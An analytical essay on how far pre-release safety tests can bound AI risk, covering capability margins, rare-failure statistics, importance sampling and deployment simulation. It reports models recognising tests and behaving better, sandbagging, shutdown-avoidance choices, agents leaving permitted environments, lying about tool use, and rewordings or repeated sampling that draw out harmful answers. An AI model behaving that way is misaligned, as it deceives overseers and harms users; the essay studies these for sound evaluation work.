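With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI's time horizon for the best new models has recently doubled every 67 to 91 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. The sevenfold gain from a larger token budget is about 2.8 doublings, which equals roughly six to eight months of progress from new models.

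Goemans, Altman and colleagues reply that gains made after testing increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best models still set the upper limit. They want other forms of oversight to supplement model testing, not replace it.

This reply seems right, but a more direct one applies to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model. The developer needs to know whether that model will stay below the threshold, and a better successor doesn't change the answer. A successor may make the old model less important, because attackers who can use the new one have little reason to use the old one. But if the new model has strong safeguards and the old one's weights are public, attackers may well prefer the old one.

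Progress in base models also affects how large the margin should be. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens, the doubling time for new models fell to between 40 and 50 days, which means newer models gained proportionally more from the extra tokens than older ones did. A margin based on last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

### Setting a safety margin

A developer could set the safety margin, δ, by collecting past capability gains by similar models on similar tasks, choosing a value near the top of the range, and adding an allowance for test error. The average gain would be too low, since about half of the gains might exceed it.

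Percentage points are a poor unit for measuring capability added after the test. A model that scores 95% can gain only five points, however much better it becomes. Time horizons and compute-equivalent gains avoid this problem because they have no fixed maximum.

The developer also has to allow for techniques that people use together. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned data gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 in mathematics. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the gain was more than 2,000. A margin based on the first technique alone would have been far too small. Most of the survey's estimates are lower limits, so a margin that allows for a gain of 20 may not be enough for a technique listed as "more than 20".

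The following example shows how long a margin might last. I invented the numbers, except for AISI's measurements. I count the margin in doublings of the time horizon, so with a margin of two doublings, the horizon can quadruple before it reaches the threshold.

| Item | Assumption | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | A horizon of 14 hours with 50 million tokens per task | Starting point |
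| Threshold | A horizon of 56 hours | Total margin of 2 doublings |
| Error in the test | The true horizon could be about 40% longer | Uses 0.5 doublings |
| Cheaper computing | The price of running the model halves every 6 months, and attackers keep spending the same amount | Uses 0.65 doublings every 6 months |
| Better scaffolds | They double the horizon in a year | Use 1 doubling every 12 months |

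The figure of 0.65 comes from AISI's result. A twentyfold increase in tokens is about 4.3 doublings and gave 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or 0.65 for each doubling of tokens. The example assumes that this continues beyond 50 million tokens and that gains from computing and scaffolds add up. The time until the margin runs out is then

(2 − 0.5) / (0.65/6 + 1/12) ≈ 7.8 months.

If a new test and any new safeguards would take two months, the developer should start before the end of the sixth month.

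How long the margin lasts depends heavily on the assumption of steady progress. If a single new scaffold doubled the horizon shortly after release, and no other scaffold helped, the margin would last only about 4.6 months. Project Naptime suggests that such jumps can happen.

An attacker could also spend more. At AISI's prices, an attempt with a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. If the same trend held, that many tokens would double the horizon 2.8 times and use up the whole margin on the first day. The developer therefore has to test with as large a budget as attackers can afford, and keep the margin for later changes.

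### When to test again

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies discussed such a buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's policy and a later version of Anthropic's relied on one implicitly.

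These policies rely on a buffer between warning signs and dangerous capabilities, which developers hope will give them time to add protection. Barnett and Thiergart think this hope is poorly supported. The buffer may be smaller than expected, so that a model becomes dangerous before the next scheduled test. A dangerous capability may also appear together with its warning sign, for instance because a better elicitation method brings out both.

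Frequent testing helps when the gap is small, but it can't detect a warning sign that never appears. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether a company tests often enough if its threshold is unclear, as thezvi complained Anthropic's was.

A calendar date is useful as a latest time for the next test, but certain events should bring the test forward:

- Someone shows that a new scaffold or prompting method substantially improves this model or a similar one.
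- The cost of running the model falls faster than the developer assumed.
- The developer gives the model new tools, longer memory or a larger token limit, or lets customers fine-tune it.
- Another company releases a model whose skills complement this one's.
- Monitoring shows that attackers are getting more out of the model than testers did.

To spot such events, Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest that developers watch benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media, and exchange information about attackers. The European Commission's code already requires some monitoring after release. AISI is also trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets, which would make frequent retesting more practical.

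Developers can forecast the gains from more computing power to some extent, because performance often rises fairly smoothly with it. Gains from new scaffolds are less predictable, and the effect of secret data is hard to estimate even now.

A new test is useful only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters, lower token limits or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects copies of published weights. The margin for an open model therefore has to last as long as anyone might want to use the model, and 7.8 months is not enough.

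## What a clean test result says about rare failures

A safety margin on capability does not help with harms that a model can already cause. For these, the developer needs a rate bound, which is an upper limit on how often the harm happens. The best possible test result is a clean one, with no failures in any test conversation.

A model with a clean test result can still cause a lot of harm after release. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test conversations without failing. If people have a billion conversations a day with it after release, it will fail about 10,000 times a day.

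### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another. The probability that it gets through n of them without failing is

(1 − p)^n.

The developer doesn't know p, but can rule out values that would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

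After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this rule, known as the rule of three, in 1983.

After a million clean conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that it is.

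Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra trials. A 99% limit is about 4.6/n, so reaching the same rate takes only about 50% more trials. But a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. To show that a model will probably fail less than once in N uses, a developer needs about 3N clean trials. For a single day at a billion conversations, that means running and checking three billion test conversations.

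By the same arithmetic, small deployments need far fewer clean trials. If a hospital uses a model for 1,000 letters a year, 3,000 clean trials on similar letters are enough to limit the expected number of failures to about one a year.

### What the rule assumes

The rule treats every test conversation as a separate piece of evidence. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

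effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a million conversations are worth about 294,000. The limit rises from 3,000 failures a day to about 10,000. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it matters.

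Developers don't always report enough to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although one of the four prompts disrupted the model about half the time. The risk to users depends on the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the card.

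The rule also assumes that the judge, the person or model that marks each answer, catches every failure. If the judge catches only a fraction c of them, the limit becomes 3/(cn), so a judge that misses half the failures doubles the limit. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle bug in a long program, a clean result puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the rule assumes that the mix of requests is the same in use as in the test. With the usual correction for a different mix, the limit becomes 3w/n if no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as in the test. Drawing test prompts from real conversations can help keep w low. But if the test leaves out a kind of request that users make, there is no finite w. As Kaur points out, harm could be concentrated in requests that users make all the time but the test almost never includes.

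Evaluation awareness weakens the limit as well. If the model recognises 80% of the test conversations and always behaves well in those, only 200,000 of the million count, and the limit rises to 15,000 failures a day.

If each template has 25 prompts, the judge catches half the failures and the model recognises 80% of the tests, these problems together could raise the limit to around 100,000 failures a day, more than thirty times the figure from the simple rule.

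### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software encountered this limit decades before language models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. That still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

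Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, calculates how long it would take to test such a system. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure isn't enough to estimate the rate reliably.

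Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable software will be after further repairs. AI developers do something similar when they find a failure, retrain the model and test it again. Butler and Finelli applied growth models to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to less than 0.1% after six. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

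Repairs also make earlier test results less useful, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that running the new version for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to be confident in a repair. Retraining can change a language model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the original failure, so clean results from before the retraining may be weak evidence about the new version.

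Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will last a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This means that the system has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The same reasoning applies to conversations instead of hours. After a million conversations without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure in the next million. At a billion conversations a day, the next million would take about 86 seconds, and the chance of getting through the whole day without a failure is about 0.1%.

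Most developers know something before testing that may give them good reason to expect a low failure rate, such as that their training method has worked before. But past success is weaker evidence than it looks. If all of a developer's previous n products met the requirement, and the developer knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product won't meet the requirement. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model sold mainly on its ability to do more.

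Testing a language model is in some ways easier than testing a flight computer, because a developer can run thousands of copies without needing an aircraft for each. Butler and Finelli recognised that testing can work for a system that is rarely used and quick to test. If their system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from over a million years to about 16 months. A popular chatbot is the opposite case, because its users generate conversations faster than testers can.

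Cheaper computing doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work and found that its basic message still held. Simulated tests had become much more extensive, but this made the reliability of the test equipment and the judge more important. After a billion clean tests, the most likely explanation may be that the judge is broken. They also rejected the idea, common among people who cited them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect.

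### How far a clean result should change a developer's mind

The rule of three provides an upper limit, but it doesn't directly tell a developer how much less worried to be after a clean result. Kaur's preprint, published in July 2026, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. If the model has an elevated risk, it fails at a rate p. If its risk is acceptable, it fails at a lower rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

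Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

To update the odds that the risk is elevated, the developer multiplies them by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

Kaur uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model would fail once in 1,000 requests and an acceptable one once in 2,000. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A developer who put the chance that the model was unsafe at 50% before the test should still put it at 44% afterward.

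Let τ be the ratio that the developer wants to reach. The number of clean trials this takes is

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

τ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on what the developer believed before the test. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, then τ should be 0.01. The table assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. I calculated the second column from Kaur's formula, and the other figures are Kaur's.

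| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Chance of elevated risk after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for τ = 0.1 | Clean prompts needed for τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

So the same clean result can be strong evidence about a common failure and almost no evidence about a rare one. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Passing all of them is strong evidence that a model doesn't fail as often as once in 100 requests, but it lowers the odds that the model fails once in 1,000 requests by less than a factor of ten.

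Kaur also calculates a rate below which no feasible benchmark is informative. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop making benchmarks larger and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has good measurements for the most serious ones.

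The calculation is sound, but the exact boundary depends on the assumed budget. If a developer could run and check ten million independent trials, the boundary would fall to about 1 in 7 million. The choice of comparison model matters less. Replacing the model that fails half as often with one that never fails would only halve the required number of trials. With either comparison, a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many trials.

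I'm less convinced by Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence. But an unsafe model would fail about five times on average, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is safe, though somewhat weaker.

### Why a good test needs few trials

Testers can try to find a procedure that makes an unsafe model fail much more often than a safe one. Doctors diagnose a peanut allergy in a similar way, using a test to which allergic and non-allergic people react differently rather than counting how often a patient falls ill at ordinary meals.

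Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure produces a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so in a safe one. The likelihood ratio of n clean results is then

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose a skilled team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then about 0.11 times as likely to fail against an unsafe model as against a safe one. If two independent teams both fail, the ratio falls to about 0.012. An ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match this, assuming that unsafe models misbehave on 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe models never do.

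If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign is only weak evidence that a model is safe, even when the team's success rate against unsafe models is high. Five independent failed campaigns would lower the ratio only to about 0.13. Kaur therefore criticises the common practice of reporting only how often attacks succeed.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, testers need a model known to be unsafe, such as one deliberately trained to misbehave. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The measured rate may also be too high for the model being considered for release, which could be harder to catch if it recognises tests. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because testers would need a model known to be safe.

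An expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. Counting the prompts as 100 trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

This approach works best when rare failures share a cause that testers can trigger, such as a hidden goal or weak refusal training, and less well when they have many unrelated causes. Unlike the rule of three, it doesn't bound the failure rate. Two failed campaigns may make it much less likely that a model is unsafe, but they don't show how often it will fail in a billion ordinary conversations. For that, developers need a way to measure or predict rates too low to observe directly.

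### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A test that records only one answer per request does not measure this variation.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing only one answer per request misses. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around refusals. For each request, they first took a single answer, in which the model always picked the most likely next word fragment, and then sampled 10,000 answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

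| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave one answer, but not when each gave 10,000. Someone who wants a harmful answer can exploit this by asking again.

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flags only 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests given to Olmo. If its mistakes were evenly spread, it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise for the Llama and Qwen models, unless those models' answers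 are much harder to judge.

### Estimating rare failures from an unsafe version

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive and still can't measure a rate of 1 in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Testers build a less safe version of the model that fails often, then correct for how much less likely the original model was to give the same answers.

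To build the unsafe version, they edit the model's activations, as Le and colleagues did to undo sandbagging. Here the edit partly removes the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which makes the model refuse less. Let x₁ to x_k be k answers from the unsafe version to a single request. For each answer x, let P(x) be the probability that the original model would give it and U(x) the probability that the unsafe version would. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of harm in the original model is

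(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ).

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time, while the original gives it once in 100,000 times. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the answer will turn up about 100 times. Each one counts as 0.0001 of a failure because the original is 10,000 times less likely to give it. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 samples, or 1 in 100,000, which is the original's true rate. Sampling the original 1,000 times would almost certainly have found nothing.

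The unsafe version mustn't be too different from the original. If it gives harmful answers in words that the original would hardly ever use, most of its samples get almost no weight and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues limit the difference by blending the two models' word choices, or by switching to the original after the first few words. They then use some of the requests to find the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

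The resulting estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions. But the main comparison excluded requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000, where the method would be most useful.

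The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, but it isn't an upper limit. If the original has an unusual way of failing that the unsafe version doesn't share, such as a harmful answer unrelated to weakened refusals, most runs would miss it and give an estimate that is too low.

Importance sampling could produce a bound if testers knew more about the unsafe version. If it were at least g times as likely as the original to give every harmful answer, then finding no harmful answers in k samples would give a 95% upper limit of

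3 / (gk).

With g = 100, a million clean samples would count as 100 million. But nobody can check every possible harmful answer, so we would have to assume the value of g. Without that assumption, we can use fewer samples for the estimate but not for the bound.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers don't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how well it would work for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

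### Small changes in wording

A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to another request with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3, a model from xAI, to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Although the rewordings were meant to preserve the meaning, not to get around refusals, they often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

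When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was slightly below 1 in a million. When the request was reworded to ask how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 19%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a different rewording of the same request raised the estimate from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

These examples show the worst of 25 rewordings, so they exaggerate the typical change. The high figures are more trustworthy than the low ones because the researchers could check them by sampling the original model directly. But the worst wordings matter most to the average risk. If one wording in 25 fails 19% of the time and the others almost never do, that wording accounts for nearly all the failures, and a developer who tested only the original wording would underestimate the average risk by a factor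 of thousands.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A few requests can account for most of the risk, so a developer needs to know how bad the worst of all users' requests will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a test with far fewer requests. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records.

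The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests from the mix that users are expected to make. For each, measure p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
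4. Extend the line to the score that only 1 in n requests would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

If Q(n) is the probability of harm that only 1 in n requests exceeds, the fitted line implies that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a),

where C = e^(b/a). This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the riskiest of 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 would then produce harm about once in 60 attempts, although the riskiest of the 1,000 tested requests would do so only once in 10,000.

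Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways.

When forecasts used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 to produce that average.

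A smaller experiment measured whether answers contained a key piece of useful information, however the model phrased it. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would elicit that information more than half the time.

The researchers also forecast how the model would behave under different system prompts. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model two-option questions in which the bad option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. From a sample of at most 1,000 system prompts, they predicted the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option under any one of up to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the model choose the bad option more than half the time. A developer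 most needs a forecast in those cases, because testing has shown no problem.

This experiment comes close to what developers want, since each system prompt represents a different deployment. But a model's answers to two-option questions may not show what it would do with real tools on a long task, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

### When a forecast can serve as a limit

These forecasts are also estimates, and those for dangerous chemicals and biological agents were too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper limit should be too low no more than 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for their forecasts, and they fit each line to only ten scores, so a slightly different set of requests could change it noticeably.

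The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same mix. If attackers invent a new way around refusals after release, their requests won't follow the line fitted to the test results. Similarly, flood records can help predict the effects of heavy rain, but not of a dam bursting upstream.

Angell and colleagues provide some support for forecasting from individual probabilities. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to accurately predict the worst cases among the rest. However, a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both groups, which made this easier than predicting responses to requests about something new.

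A developer could turn a forecast into a rough limit by adding a margin large enough to have covered the error in 95% of past forecasts. Those errors were so large that the margin might have to be a factor of 1,000 or more. It would also be reliable only for forecasts that extrapolate about as far as the past ones did. Jones and colleagues never predicted more than a thousandfold beyond the size of their test, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

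## Covering the range of real use

Pre-release tests can bound how often a model will cause harm only if the test conversations resemble the ones people will have with it. This condition often isn't met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to describe how pre-release results don't reliably predict a model's performance in use.

Developers can try to close the gap between tests and real use by writing tests for more kinds of use. They can also take past conversations with real users and have a new model respond to them, which OpenAI has tried on a large scale.

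### What a test can leave out

Real use varies in at least seven ways that matter for safety. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Dimension | A narrow test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Requests for weapons and malware | Bad advice about a drug dose |
| Users | Adults who state clearly what they want | Children, or people in a crisis |
| Language | English | Harmful answers that appear only in languages with little safety training |
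| Length of conversation | One question and one answer | A refusal that gives way after several follow-ups |
| Tools and connected data | No tools | An agent that deletes files or sends out private data |
| System instructions | None | A company's instruction to keep customers talking |
| Number of interacting agents | One | Two pricing agents that settle on a high price |

Settings and instructions can change the same model's results a great deal. Cisco, which sells security products, ran multi-message attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test in which Claude agents strayed outside their permitted environment far less often once the system prompt stated the rules.

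Anthropic has tested how Claude responds to single messages about suicide and self-harm. Three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time when the message involved a clear risk. The company ran the tests without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. The results help in comparing models, but they don't show how often a product with its own instructions would respond inappropriately in a long conversation.

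Testing every combination of conditions isn't practical. Suppose a developer distinguishes 10 kinds of harm, 5 kinds of user, 20 languages, 3 lengths of conversation, 10 sets of tools, 10 system prompts, and one agent or several. That makes 600,000 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so showing it for every combination would take about 1.8 billion trials. Developers can merge combinations only if they have a reason to expect them to behave alike.

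Leaving out even a small share of uses can ruin a rate bound. Let c be the coverage, here the share of real uses that belong to kinds the tests include, and let u be the upper limit on the rate of harm in those uses. If the developer knows nothing about the rest, the limit for all uses together is

c × u + (1 − c).

With 99% coverage and a tested limit of 1 in a million, the overall limit is still about 1 in 100. The true rate is probably much lower, since untested uses are unlikely to cause harm every time. But the developer has to argue for that separately, because the tests provide no evidence about uses they didn't cover.

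### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can include the right situations and still have poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures what the testers care about. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail to support anyone in distress or direct them to human help. A higher score could therefore go with a worse outcome for the people the test is meant to protect.

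Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in ordinary conditions. It was poor in OpenAI's study of whether models heed warnings, where all six models did worse in the test than in similar real use. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only 5% to 24% of them, compared with 57% to 84% of test cases.

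Heeding warnings was a reasonable thing to measure, so fixing the problem would have required a more realistic situation rather than a better scoring rule. Realism wouldn't help the refusal test, because even a perfectly realistic conversation would get the wrong score.

### One message or a whole conversation

*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published on November 13, 2026, recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It defines a safety test as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its capabilities. The harm can be unintended, as when someone asks about the right dose of a drug.

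One of the main recommendations is to test whole conversations. People often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless, but together they show an intention to target vulnerable people.

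A fixed list of messages can't adapt to the model's answers, so Anthropic has another AI model play the user. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This method covers many more conversations than people could write by hand, but only the approaches that the simulated user tries. Real scammers may be more inventive or more patient.

Scores from tests of whole conversations aren't directly comparable with scores from single messages. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer to each message, and the chances are independent, about 10% of ten-message conversations will contain at least one bad answer. The failure rate is about ten times higher even though earlier messages haven't made later failures more likely. To detect the effect of gradual escalation, testers need to compare the rate of bad answers at the first message, the fifth and so on.

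Anthropic also recommends counting both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate questions as mistakes, so that a model can't improve its score by refusing more often. Testers should compare AI judges' ratings with those of human experts because the judges can be biased. They may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company, or rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though harmful instructions follow.

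Some of these aims conflict with the safety of the testing. Ryan reports that, after incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. That reduces the chance of an accident but leaves less evidence about models that have internet access in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Writing better tests still requires someone to think of the situations in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) takes the situations from past conversations instead. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT about a tax form and then asked a follow-up question. The researchers keep the conversation through the follow-up question, discard the old model's reply to it and have the unreleased model write a new one.

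The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model, together with the conversation before each message.
2. Have the new model answer each message in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader, and count how often each kind occurs. The rate in the simulation serves as the forecast.
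5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

A random sample of real use includes each kind of use about as often as it occurs, so testers don't have to list the uses or guess how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mostly on whether the sample is big enough and whether the search can detect the misbehaviour in it. The last step also makes the forecast easy to check, which is rare among safety tests.

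The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the answers.

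The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, and use through Codex or the API, which other companies use to build on the model. The main results therefore cover ordinary use of ChatGPT but leave out most products that other companies build.

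### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

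The gap is impressive, but the sample is small. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts came from extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation is correct in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with little change, the simulation is correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

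Difficult prompts are also less suited to this purpose because they test situations chosen because an older model failed in them, and a new model may fail in others. They are still useful for testing how well a model handles difficult situations.

The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The two correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because common misbehaviours stay more common than rare ones. Assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one provides a tougher comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average.

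The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
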